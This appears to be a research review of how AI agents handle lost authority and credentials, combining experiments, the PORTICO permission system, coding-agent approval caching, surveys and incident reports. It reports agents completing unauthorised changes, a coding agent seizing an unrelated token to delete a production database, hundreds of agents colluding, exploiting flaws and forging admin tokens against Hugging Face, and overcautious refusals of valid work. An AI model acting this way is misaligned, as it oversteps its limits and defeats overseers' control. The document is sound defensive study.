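After the agent's first preparation or write, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact on which it depended. There were three versions:

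- **Silence.** The agent received no signal.
- **Notice.** The result of the preparation step included a factual notice of the change.
- **Status tool.** The agent could ask whether its authority still held, but nobody prompted it to.

Each version had 36 runs per model, with two different changes for each task. The table counts the runs in which the agent finished the task through an unauthorised change, on a service that didn't check for authority.

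| Model | Silence | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it used the status tool after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

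Fable has fewer runs because Anthropic's safety filter blocked many as possible cyberattacks. The share blocked varied by task, so Fable's figures come from a selected set of runs and aren't directly comparable with the others.

In 22 of the 36 cases under silence, the agent had no way to discover the change, so completing the task was bound to be unauthorised. The high numbers therefore don't mean that the models disobeyed. In the other 14 cases, rereading the record would have revealed the change, but GPT-5.6 Sol still completed 8 of them without authority, and Sonnet 5.5 completed 9.

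Notifying the agent that its authority had changed helped much more than giving it a tool to check. Sonnet 5.5 obeyed every notice but seldom used the tool, which reduced its unauthorised completions only from 30 to 22. GPT-5.6 Sol checked in nearly every run and did almost as well with the tool as with the notice. A company can't count on another model to check, so it should send a notice as soon as authority changes.

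Timing explains much of Qwen's poor result under notice. In 12 of its 15 unauthorised completions, it sent the write together with the preparation request, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs that were identical until the change, using only pairs in which the notice came before any write. In these pairs, unauthorised completions fell from 17 to 0 out of 20 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 14 to 3 out of 22 for Qwen.

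When the service checked authority in the same step as the write, no unauthorised change went through for any model. This follows from the design because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. The service could more easily have erred by refusing legitimate changes, but it refused none in runs where authority stayed the same.

The 18 tasks were artificial, and each model did each task once per condition. The results show that models respond to a notice, but not how often a deployed agent will act without authority.

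Ordinary tests may not reveal that an agent has acted after its authority ended. Santos-Grueiro took three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an established benchmark, and withdrew permission just before the first change to the database. On an unprotected service, Gemma, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet made the unauthorised change in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's scorer gave every run full marks because it checks only whether the final database matches the expected one. Using such a benchmark to choose an agent would reward completing tasks without authority.

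### Publishing code after losing permission

A longer experiment used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Each model had to fix two old bugs in Requests, a popular Python library, then test and publish the repair. The release service had separate permissions for *production*, the version that users receive, and *staging*, a trial version. Under the instructions, the agent had to publish to staging if it lost permission for production.

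Each model did both tasks twice under each condition. The table combines the 12 runs per condition by GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet.

| What happened to production permission | Published to production with permission | Published to staging | Published to production without permission | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stayed in force | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The owner withdrew it with a notice | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
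| The owner withdrew it silently, and the service checked | 0 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| The owner withdrew it silently, and the service didn't check | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 |

Four of the runs in the last row also published to staging later. The code passed its tests in all 12 runs, so a reviewer who looked only at the code would have found nothing wrong.

The agents could have asked for the current status, but when permission was withdrawn silently, none did so before first trying to publish. This caused no harm with the check in place, because the service refused and the agents could use the fallback. Qwen and Gemma got as far as publishing in only 2 of 32 runs. In the others, they often reached the step limit first, so their results provide little evidence about lost permission.

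One reason the agents moved to staging so readily is that their instructions named it. Most companies don't have a safe destination set up for every action. For the refunds, though, a company could let an agent that has lost its permission save the remaining 400 as drafts for a person to send.

### How long a reservation outlives revocation

A service can check authority and make a change in one step only if it controls both the approvals and the records, and these are often in different companies' systems. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*. The approval service issues a permit that covers one exact action, works once and expires after a time τ. The service that holds the records uses up the permit in the same step as it makes the change.

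If the owner withdraws approval just after the approval service issues a reservation, the reservation still works. How long it can last depends on the two clocks. Suppose each clock may differ from the true time by at most ε:

1. The approval service's clock is fast by ε, so it writes an expiry time that is really τ + ε after issue.
2. The other service's clock is slow by ε, so it reaches that expiry time another ε later.

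The longest possible delay between issue and use is therefore

τ + 2ε.

With a 10-second reservation and clocks accurate to one second, a withdrawn approval could still take effect up to 12 seconds after issue. A company that can't accept this must be able to cancel reservations, or make both services commit the change together.

The bound is a reason to make τ as short as possible, but a reservation that is too short expires before the agent's software can use it. Santos-Grueiro measured this with 16 workers, each changing a different record at the same time.

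| Reservation lifetime | Changes completed, all workers in one process on a desktop computer | Changes completed, a separate process for each worker, with services on two cloud machines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0% | Not measured |
| 100 milliseconds | 0.13% | 96.75% |
| 300 milliseconds | Not measured | 100% |
| 1 second | 98.69% | 100% |
| 10 seconds | 100% | Not measured |

In the desktop setup, the workers had to wait for one another, and the typical delay between receiving a reservation and using it was 342 milliseconds. With separate processes, the delay was about 21 milliseconds. A 100-millisecond reservation was useless in the desktop setup, and about 3% of the changes were lost when it was used with separate processes. The right lifetime depends on how long the agent's software takes to use a reservation, so a company should measure that delay before setting the lifetime.

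Making the reservations last longer didn't help when all 16 workers tried to change the same record. The first change moved the record to a new version, and the other 15 reservations applied to the old one, so only one change in 16, or 6.25%, could succeed.

These measurements cover expiry over milliseconds and seconds. They show the effect of a credential lifetime shorter than a single action, but not what happens when a credential expires in the middle of an eight-hour repair. The tests across services also withdrew approval before the reservation was issued. Santos-Grueiro checked withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime only with simulated clocks.

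### Ending a permission when its subgoal ends

A fixed lifetime rarely matches the work exactly. A 15-minute permission leaves an agent with 11 minutes of unnecessary access if it needs a file for four minutes, and expires too early if it needs the file for 20. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), published in June, presents PORTICO, a system that ties the permission to the agent's subgoal instead.

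PORTICO sits between a coding agent and its tools and enforces a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what is forbidden, and which events end a temporary permission. In the main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to `src/api.py` and carry it over into `src/serialization.py`.

1. At the start, the agent can use only the API file, its test and the command that runs the test.
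2. It tries to read some packaging notes. PORTICO refuses, because the contract forbids it.
3. It asks for access to the serialization file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO creates a temporary *handle*, a reference that the agent must use to open the file.
4. The agent reads and edits the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws the handle.
6. The agent tries to use the old handle again. PORTICO refuses.

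PORTICO relies on trusted events, such as the result of a test that PORTICO itself started, a change of phase recorded by the software that manages the task, or a decision by a person. The agent's own claim that it has finished or needs more time doesn't count. After a permission ends, the agent needs a new trusted event to get it back.

To isolate the effect of withdrawal, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both systems completed all ten test runs and stayed within the contract while the subgoal was open. When the agent later tried to reuse the permission, PORTICO refused all ten attempts and the comparison system allowed all ten.

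This split is expected from the design, so it mainly confirms that the program works. It also measures remaining access rather than damage. Another test came closer to measuring damage. In six cases, Qwen3-Coder 30B used a temporary permission once for legitimate work, then received a malicious instruction to use it again after the subgoal had ended. The harmful actions involved changing files, altering version-control data and sending data over a network. All six succeeded on the comparison system and none succeeded with PORTICO.

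If a malicious instruction had arrived before the tests passed, the permission would still have been active, and PORTICO would have had to rely on the permission's scope.

Ending a permission only when the tests pass also creates a weakness, because an agent can keep the permission by making sure they fail. A hijacked or misaligned agent could leave a small error in the code and keep returning to the serialization file for hours. PORTICO also allows a permission to end with the current phase or the whole run, but a long phase would still leave the agent plenty of time to misuse it. A fixed time limit would be a sensible backup, so that the permission ends when the tests pass or after an hour, whichever comes first.

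### The cost of withdrawing access too early

Starting with very little access made many tasks impossible unless the agent could get temporary permissions. On 37 coding tasks, many of which needed an extra file or tool, PORTICO succeeded in 87% of runs with temporary permissions and 21% without them. A fixed list of permitted tools, the same for every task, succeeded in 97% of runs, but some of those runs went outside the contract, while none of PORTICO's did.

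In further tests on real Python projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 runs, while a version that left permissions in place for the whole task completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission while the agent still needed it, and some gave the agent no trusted way to ask for it again. Some agents also didn't request a new permission when they could have.

This drawback can vary. In other runs on real projects, with one model and 14 contracts, PORTICO and all the alternatives completed every task. A company can reduce the drawback by writing better contracts, but Santos-Grueiro didn't measure how long they take to write or how often two people would write the same contract.

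When an agent loses access too early, the failure is at least visible, because the task stays unfinished and somebody can find out why. An unnecessary permission can go unnoticed until an attacker uses it.

### What agents do after a refusal

A refused agent can look for a permitted way forward, repeat the request, give up or try to get around the limit. In the 18-task study, each model faced 42 cases in which it could recover legitimately, for example by obtaining approval for the new version of a record. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered in 30, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable recovered in all 29 cases that its provider's filter let it finish. In another 66 cases per model, the owner had permanently withdrawn authority, so stopping was correct.

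After a refusal, the models usually checked what had changed before trying again. One experiment used LangChain, a common framework for building agents. A person approved a request, and the software carried it out later. The owner changed a record after the agent made its request. LangChain by itself applied all 28 affected writes, and the models had no chance to intervene between the change and the write. With a check in place, the service refused the same 28 writes. In all 20 runs by the four larger models, the agent then read the record again. Across these runs, the agents made 19 authorised writes and no unauthorised ones.

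An agent can also make its own approval obsolete. In one task, each model sent two changes together, both approved for version 7 of a ticket. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the service refused the second. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemma read the new version and got fresh approval. Fable got approval by sending the request again. Sonnet read the ticket and stopped. Qwen kept sending changes in groups and never completed the second change.

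A rule that is too broad can cause unnecessary refusals. In the LangChain experiments, an approval applied to the whole ticket, so a change to a field the agent had never used still cancelled the approval. This caused three or four refusals per model, which an approval tied only to the relevant fields would have avoided.

Models can also be too cautious. In a simpler test, each model received a record showing whether its authority was still valid and had to either make the change or abandon it. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in only 4 of 215 cases marked as invalid, but it also abandoned all 54 valid ones. It proposed checking the authority again, which the test didn't allow. An agent that stopped whenever its authority was in doubt would be safe but would rarely finish a long task.

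Some agents keep requesting actions after their permission has ended. In 20 runs on four PORTICO tasks designed to tempt them to do this, agents made 67 forbidden requests. PORTICO blocked all 67, and only five runs finished the task. A looser filter let all 20 runs finish but also allowed ten forbidden actions. A high completion rate after a refusal can therefore mean that the agent found a gap in the rules.

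The most worrying response to losing authority would be to look for another credential. Neither of Santos-Grueiro's studies was designed to measure this, and the recoveries they describe used permitted routes. Two earlier results suggest that agents might do it even without an attacker. In the tool-choice experiments of Yang and colleagues, agents often switched to a more powerful tool when an ordinary one returned a temporary error. In *Optional Traps*, a legitimate agent used a "leaked" key although it already held the right one. Neither experiment involved a refusal for lack of authority, so they don't show how often a refused agent would do the same. A direct test would leave a working but unauthorised key within an agent's reach, let the agent's own token expire during a long task, and count how often the agent uses the key.

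## How deployed agents and organisations handle credentials

Observing real products and companies can show how common a practice is, but rarely whether it prevented harm, because that depends on what would have happened without it. Some of the most detailed observations concern coding agents. When a coding agent runs on a laptop under its user's own account, the main limit on its authority is often an approval prompt, which the user must accept before the agent runs a command or changes a file.

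### What coding agents save after an approval

Many products can save the user's answer to a permission prompt so that the same prompt doesn't keep appearing. A saved approval adds to the agent's authority, and one that outlasts its task is a standing privilege. In *When Consent Outlives Context*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eight coding agents to see what each one saves. They then approved actions, changed one detail at a time and checked whether the prompt came back. Six of the eight versions tested came out between 27 August and 8 September 2026.

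| Product | What it saves | What a later action has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | A rule allowing a command | The opening words of the command |
| Gemini CLI | A rule allowing a command | The name of the program |
| Goose | A rule allowing a tool | The name of the tool |
| OpenCode | A rule allowing a command | The exact command |
| Cline | A setting | The type of action |
| Continue | A setting | The policy for that tool |
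| OpenHands | A permission for the current conversation | Nothing more specific |
| Aider | Refusals only | The question in the prompt |

Suppose a user approves `python3 runner.py`, a command that runs one Python program, and lets the product save the approval. Codex saves both words, so the rule covers that program with any further options. Gemini CLI saves only `python3`, which covers every Python program on the machine. Goose saves the name of its command-line tool, so the approval covers any command.

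Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose save their rules for approved commands in files that later sessions load. OpenCode limits its rules to one project, and OpenHands limits its permission to one conversation. A Codex rule also applies in other projects. It contains the start of the command and the decision to allow it, but not the task, the project or the user's reason, so it isn't tied to any purpose the user had in approving the command.

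Saved approvals can accumulate quickly. As they worked through a series of harmless command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured the share of later actions that no longer needed approval, counting only actions that would have needed it at the start. In Goose, the share was 100% after one task. In Gemini CLI, it was 12% after one task, 44% after two and 84% after 64. Codex and OpenCode reached only 12% and 11% after 64 tasks, so matching the exact command was barely stricter than matching its opening words. These figures apply to a user who saves approvals throughout, and it isn't possible to tell from the source code how many users do.

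In staged attacks on Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose, saved approvals raised the success rate by an average of 24.9 percentage points.

Even a command that exactly matches one the user approved can do something they never approved, because the file it runs may have changed. Zhang and colleagues suggest saving the relevant facts with the approval and asking the user again if those facts change. Having every approval expire when its task ends would also work, but the user would then have to approve the same routine command again in the next task.

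### Approvals that covered the wrong action

Vendors have had to fix flaws of this kind. In the paper on checking authority at the moment of the action, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories (public notices of flaws in released software). Thirteen concern the open-source agent OpenClaw, and the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code have two each.

Santos-Grueiro fixed the selection rules before reading the advisories. Each notice had to name:

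- a version that fixed the flaw
- an approval, a list of permitted commands or an operator's policy
- a lasting effect outside what that approval, list or policy allowed.

The rules excluded errors in interpreting commands, forged approvals, approvals the agent gave itself, and actions that ran with no approval. Santos-Grueiro also excluded four other advisories because they were debatable. An AI agent independently applied the rules to all 21 advisories and reached the same decision on 18.

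In 12 of the 17 cases, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For example, when a user of OpenClaw gave standing approval for a file transfer on one machine, the product also allowed the transfer on another. The fix ties the approval to the machine.

In the other five cases, the approval stayed valid after the facts it was based on had changed. In one OpenClaw case, a user approved a command that ran a script, the script's contents then changed, and OpenClaw ran the new version under the old approval. The fix compares the script with a snapshot taken at the time of approval.

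A shorter lifetime would have done little about the first 12, because an approval that covers the wrong machine does so as soon as it is granted. It could have helped with the other five only if the approval had expired before the product acted on it, and an attacker may be able to rewrite a script immediately after it is approved. Each of the 17 fixes instead checks a specific fact, such as the machine, the script or the full text of the command, and most do so when the action runs.

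Developers who look for such flaws and publish them will produce more advisories than developers who don't, so the large number of advisories from OpenClaw doesn't show that it was the least safe product. The advisories also establish only that the flaws existed in released software, not that anyone exploited them.

Toolkits for building agents differ in what they check before running an approved action. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting requests by their position in a list, and the OpenHands toolkit runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or outside facts when the action runs. OpenAI's toolkit ties each decision to one request and a fingerprint of its details. This should catch a changed request, but the fingerprint would stay the same if a script were rewritten under the same name.

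### What companies report about their agents' credentials

Company-wide practice is harder to observe, and most figures come from surveys by firms that sell related products. One of the largest is a 2026 survey by Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. Postman also has a product called Passport that controls which APIs people and agents may use (Chehab, 2026, *Enterprises*), so it benefits if readers conclude that agents' credentials are poorly managed.

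Postman surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, software architects and executives. A quarter of the organisations had agents calling their APIs in production, according to *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Haven't worked out how agents' credentials and identity should work | About 40% |
| Let agents use the same credentials as other programs | About 30% |
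| Give every agent its own identity | About a third |
| Have no formal process for managing agents | A third |
| Keep a list of the agents they run | Less than a quarter |
| Have a process for retiring an agent | 9% |

Pogorelec doesn't quote the questions or say whether these shares include organisations that have no agents in production. That matters most for the first row, because three-quarters of the organisations had no agents in production, and many of them may not have needed to settle the matter yet. The respondents are individuals, and some may work for the same employer.

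The second row describes a practical problem. If an agent uses the same key as five other programs, the company can't revoke the agent's access without stopping the other five, and it can't easily tell from its logs which requests were the agent's. The last row is at least as troubling, because without a process for retiring an agent, its credentials may well keep working until they expire, and those with no expiry date could outlast the agent by years.

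Among companies that called themselves "API-first", meaning they design the interface before the software around it, 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that weren't API-first at all. The API-first companies did worse on this measure even though they were more likely to list their agents, name an owner for each and give each one an identity. They also ran many more agents. Postman's researchers warn that this is a correlation, and that the API-first group overrepresented executives and directors, who may not know what their teams do each day.

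None of these survey answers shows how many agents hold purpose-bound, expiring credentials, because an agent with its own identity can still hold a permanent administrator key. To measure this, survey questions would have to cover what an agent's credential permits, when it expires and whether the agent can renew it without new approval.

Surveys of security worries are even weaker evidence of practice, because respondents may be worried about their own weak controls or about somebody else's that they have read about. The wording can also shift between publications. Postman's *2025 State of the API Report* (2025) lists "unauthorized agent access" as a top security risk for 51% of developers. The company's press release, *One in Four Developers Now Design APIs for AI Agents* (2025), gives 50.8% and describes the worry as "unauthorized or excessive API calls". These are different concerns,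 since an agent can make too many calls while staying within its permissions. The release calls this the developers' "biggest worry", but respondents could evidently choose more than one, since two other worries drew 49% and 45.95%. Okta's *Businesses at Work 2026* (2026), from a company that sells identity software, reports that 58% of executives named AI governance and oversight as their top security concern about agents.

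### Leaked keys that still work

There is better evidence on how long ordinary keys remain usable after a leak, because outsiders can test the keys themselves. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked keys and passwords, has repeatedly retested keys that it found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. Its *State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports that nearly 70% were still valid in January 2025 and over 64% in January 2026.

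| Year of the leak | Share still valid |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 64% |
| 2023 | 66% |
| 2024 | 70% |
| 2025 | 77% |

If keys from different years are comparable, owners who disable a leaked key mostly do so early. About 23% of the keys from 2025 had stopped working, compared with 36% of those from 2022, which had been exposed for about three years longer. Only about one in twelve of the remaining 2022 keys stopped working between the two tests. At that rate, it would take nearly another eight years to halve the number that still work, whereas a one-hour token would have expired within an hour of leaking.

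The 64% covers only keys that were valid when GitGuardian checked them, not all leaked credentials, and many short-lived tokens would have expired by then. GitGuardian also says that about 46% of critical secrets have no vendor-provided way to check whether they still work, so those are probably missing from the sample. A valid key may also give access to very little. The figures show that long-lived keys often go unrevoked for years after a leak, but not how many were misused.

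GitGuardian's explanation is that companies can't replace keys without risking an outage. An engineer may not know which programs depend on an old key until they stop working. Deleting the leaked copy isn't enough, because one live secret turns up in an average of eight places on the same machine, according to a GitGuardian finding cited by Chehab. Expiry disables every copy at once, but it can cause the same outage if a forgotten program can't renew its key. A company that wants short-lived keys therefore has to automate renewal first, as Let's Encrypt found with website certificates.

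These keys belonged to all kinds of software, and GitGuardian doesn't count agents' keys separately. But there is little reason to expect agents' keys to be handled better at companies where agents share keys with other programs.

GitGuardian also reports that long-lived credentials account for about 60% of "policy violations". This is a share of the violations rather than of all credentials. A company that bans long-lived keys will record more of these violations than one that allows them, even if both have the same keys.

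### Whether just-in-time access reduces harm

Companies that grant access just in time appear to have published no measurements of how much harm this prevents. Existing accounts mostly describe how a company introduced new controls.

Chehab describes in some detail how Postman handled credentials for its own staff and agents. The company first searched its engineers' computers for stored secrets and found that a single laptop accounted for 14% of the total risk, as Postman scored it. It then ran Passport for two weeks without enforcing any rules, to learn which APIs people used. Asking them wouldn't have worked, because most could name only some of the APIs. Any system that relies on people to declare in advance what access a task needs could run into the same problem.

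Agents were easier to limit, because their code lists the calls they can make. Before first running Yoda, its sales and marketing agent, Postman read the agent's code and limited it to 16 credentials from 12 providers and 42 endpoints (the individual addresses an API offers). Yoda never receives the keys, and Postman can cut off its access immediately.

This does reduce Yoda's authority, but the limit covers its whole job rather than one task. If a task needs three of the 42 endpoints, a hijacked Yoda can still use the other 39. As with any proxy, keeping the keys from Yoda prevents their theft but not the misuse of permitted endpoints.

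Counting endpoints doesn't measure how much harm just-in-time access prevents. A company could estimate this by introducing such access in some teams before others and comparing their incidents. Comparing companies that use it with companies that don't would be misleading, because the careful ones may have fewer incidents for other reasons, or may record more because they look harder. In Postman's survey, for example, API-first companies were better organised yet shared more credentials, probably because they ran more agents.

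Serious incidents are so rare that even a staged introduction of these limits might take years to show clearly whether they work. Refused requests would accumulate faster, so a company could count the requests that use an expired token or exceed a token's scope, then investigate a sample. Many will turn out to be accidental, such as when a program renews its token too late. The rest would give a minimum count of the misuse attempts that the limits stopped, although an attacker might have found another way in.

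### How carefully people approve requests

Many of these systems ask a person to decide when the rules don't settle a request, so their protection depends partly on how carefully people read. The overall approval rate is a poor measure of this. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a reviewer who stops only the harmful ones approves 99.9% of requests, barely less than the 100% approved by someone who never reads them.

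A company would learn more by inserting test requests that a careful reader should refuse, much as Hartman's broker design would occasionally present a harmless request as suspicious. It should also count the actions that no person was asked to approve. In the test of Goose, every action after the first task went through without a prompt, so a study of that user's approvals would have missed those actions.

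Hospitals have long dealt with a related problem. Doctors and nurses sometimes need a record that their normal permissions don't cover, and a refusal could harm the patient. Many hospital systems therefore let staff override the refusal and leave auditors to look for misuse afterwards. *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems* (Røstad and Edsberg, 2006) examined the access logs of a Norwegian hospital that relied heavily on such overrides and found them "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions".

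Stated reasons are much less useful to auditors once overrides are routine. An auditor can read every reason and ask about the odd ones if staff override the system a few times a month, but if they do it all day, they will enter "needed for treatment" nearly every time, including for any override made out of curiosity. Auditors can count overrides from the logs, but they can't tell from an entry alone which uses were improper or whether the prospect of an audit deterred anyone.

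Agents could reach the same point quickly. In Noyan's experiment with predicted permissions, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. An agent with 200 such tasks a day would need about 46 exceptions. Unlike a busy nurse, an agent can also write a specific and plausible reason for every one, so an auditor couldn't look for careless wording. A better use of the log is to find the permissions that agents repeatedly request for legitimate work and add them, as narrowly as possible, to the normal scope for those tasks. The remaining exceptions might then be few enough for a person to examine properly.

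## What recorded incidents show

Unlike a survey, an incident report can trace harm to a particular credential. People directly involved have published accounts of four incidents from 2025 and 2026. The important details in each are which credential the agent or attacker used, how they got it, what it permitted and how long it stayed valid. Any claim about whether a tighter credential would have changed the outcome is an inference, because nobody can rerun the incident.

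### The stolen Drift tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Many businesses had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records. In August 2025, an attacker used the connection's OAuth tokens to copy data from those businesses. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attacker had also stolen refresh tokens, and that Google's investigators knew of over 700 "potentially impacted" organisations. The number that lost data may be lower.

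*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker was active from 8 August or earlier until at least 18 August. The attacker's Drift tokens gave access to customer accounts, support cases, user lists and sales opportunities. The attacker exported large amounts of this data and searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's access and refresh tokens. The report doesn't explain how the attacker first got the tokens or how long each one was due to last.

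Of the four cases, this one best supports short token lifetimes, because the attacker copied tokens and used them for at least ten days. If every token had expired within an hour and the attacker could not renew them, the attacker would have lost access for nearly all of that time. The attacker averaged 700 organisations in ten days, or about one every 20 minutes, and at that pace would have reached about three in an hour. This estimate is probably too low, since an attacker who knew the tokens would soon expire could have copied data from many organisations at once.

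But the attacker also had refresh tokens, and could have used them to replace a one-hour access token every hour until 20 August. Larsen and colleagues advise Salesforce customers to set session timeouts, which help against someone who has stolen only the session. To stop this attacker, the refresh tokens would also have had to expire quickly or require proof of a separate key that the attacker didn't have. Even that might not have been enough if the attacker could still get into the place where Drift stored its tokens and steal each new one.

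A chat agent works all day and its task never ends, so checking for an open task at each token renewal would not have helped. Checking where requests came from might have worked. Of the 20 network addresses the investigators listed, 18 were exits from Tor, a network that hides where traffic originates. If Salesforce had accepted the tokens only from Drift's own servers, the attacker would have needed to break into one of those servers as well.

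The attacker was mainly looking for credentials, including long-term AWS keys that customers had left in their Salesforce data. Short lifetimes would have helped here too, because an old support case would then have contained only expired keys. The damage therefore depended on how long each secret in the stolen data stayed valid, as well as on the lifetimes of Drift's own tokens.

A narrower scope might have reduced the damage at each organisation. A sales chat agent plausibly needs to look up the customer it is talking to, but it probably doesn't need to export thousands of support cases. A daily limit on records would have slowed the copying without interfering with ordinary chats.

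In the same incident, the scope of some tokens did limit the attacker. These tokens were for Drift's email connection, and the attacker used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. They worked only for accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, so the attacker couldn't use them to read anyone else's mail at the same company.

### The PocketOS database

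PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, a post by its founder, Crane, describes the deletion of the company's production database in April 2026. The company was using Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, for a routine task in its staging environment. The agent found that a credential didn't match and decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

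The agent searched for a token that would let it delete the volume and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Someone at PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to particular operations or environments, so this one could also delete production data. Crane doesn't mention an expiry date. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the recent backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

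The details about the token come from Crane alone, but the deletion and the recovery have some support beyond Crane's word. Crane quotes Railway's chief executive as saying in an early reply that this "1000% shouldn't be possible", which at least doesn't dispute the deletion. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the data was eventually recovered, and Particle.news adds that Railway restored it from off-site backups.

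Crane also published the agent's explanation of its actions and called it a confession. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The Verge advises caution about details that come from the chatbot. A model asked why it did something produces a plausible explanation that may not be the real cause, so the agent's answer can't confirm that it made this guess.

If Crane is right about the token, limiting it to domain changes would have prevented this deletion. The agent could still have done harm with such a token, for example by removing the domains that customers used to reach PocketOS, but that would have been much easier to repair.

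A shorter lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent found it. It quite likely would have if someone had created it for a single change and set it to expire after an hour. The deletion took nine seconds, so no practical lifetime would have prevented it once the agent had a working token.

The experiments on lost authority left open whether an agent that runs into a credential problem would look for another credential. By Crane's account, the PocketOS agent did, with no attacker involved. Limiting the credential that PocketOS had issued for the staging task wouldn't have helped, because the agent used a different one.

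### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to exploit software flaws, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

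No outsider steered these agents. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they hoped data on Hugging Face would show how the test was scored. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, which makes the incident the clearest of the four cases of misaligned agents doing serious harm.

The agents used several kinds of credential, and OpenAI had deliberately issued only the first:

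- **A shared credential for an internal package store.** OpenAI gave it to many agents so that they could download software.
- **Hugging Face users' tokens.** The users' tokens were already exposed on the internet, and they allowed the agents to upload data.
- **Hugging Face's internal credentials.** The agents took these from its servers after exploiting flaws in its software.
- **Tokens the agents made themselves.** Agents that had obtained a signing key could create new tokens that services accepted as genuine.

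In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says that agents used the shared credential in May to leave messages for one another in the package store. They were misusing permissions they already had, which required no flaw in the software. In June, agents exploited a flaw to gain administrator access with the same credential. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new runs in early July and rebuilt the store. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages there and a new route to the internet. Removing the credential had closed one route, but the agents could still reach the store and look for others.

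On 10 July, an agent found the exposed user tokens. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two working credentials. Neither account gives the tokens' age or expiry date. About 19 hours after the discovery, an agent first made a Hugging Face server disclose internal data. If the tokens had lasted an hour, they would have expired long before that disclosure, and most would probably have been useless when the agent found them.

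The agents might still have got in using an ordinary account that could upload data instead of a stolen one. Some were trying to open accounts of their own, and Hugging Face turned some agents away as bots. A narrower scope on the exposed tokens would probably have made little difference either, since the attack began with an upload, which ordinary users also do.

OpenAI says the agents then went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Credentials that expired after five minutes would have had limited effect, because agents that control a server can usually take each new credential as it arrives.

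Scope mattered more at this stage. One agent obtained a temporary credential for a single server and could read that server's details, but Hugging Face's systems refused its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Another agent took a credential that led to a management tool covering about 54 destinations. Because the agents shared what they found, one overly broad credential could undo the benefit of many narrow ones.

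Expiry offers even less protection when agents can make their own tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to create a new administrator token. Expiry dates on the earlier agents' tokens could not prevent this, because anyone with the key could set a new date. To stop them, OpenAI would have had to replace the signing key or keep it in hardware that signs only approved requests.

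Revocation did have an effect. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. Wijk and colleagues describe how three of the remaining agents reacted on 13 July. One found that a token had expired, considered making a new one, discovered that it lacked the access to do so and decided to wait. Another took the refusal as a sign that the service was overloaded. A third told the message board that the token no longer worked. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often agents would look for a replacement.

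### What limits can do about access that nobody issued

A credential issuer can refuse an agent only when the agent requests access from it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not have to declare a purpose before using a third party's token, and Hugging Face had no record of the tasks OpenAI had given them. A purpose check by OpenAI would have covered only the access that OpenAI granted.

The limits that would have helped were therefore on other people's credentials. If Hugging Face users' tokens had expired quickly, or had required a separate key, a copy in a public dataset would have been of little use. The company that runs an agent can't impose such limits on every service the agent might reach, but it can keep the agent off the network and avoid leaving its own keys where the agent can read them.

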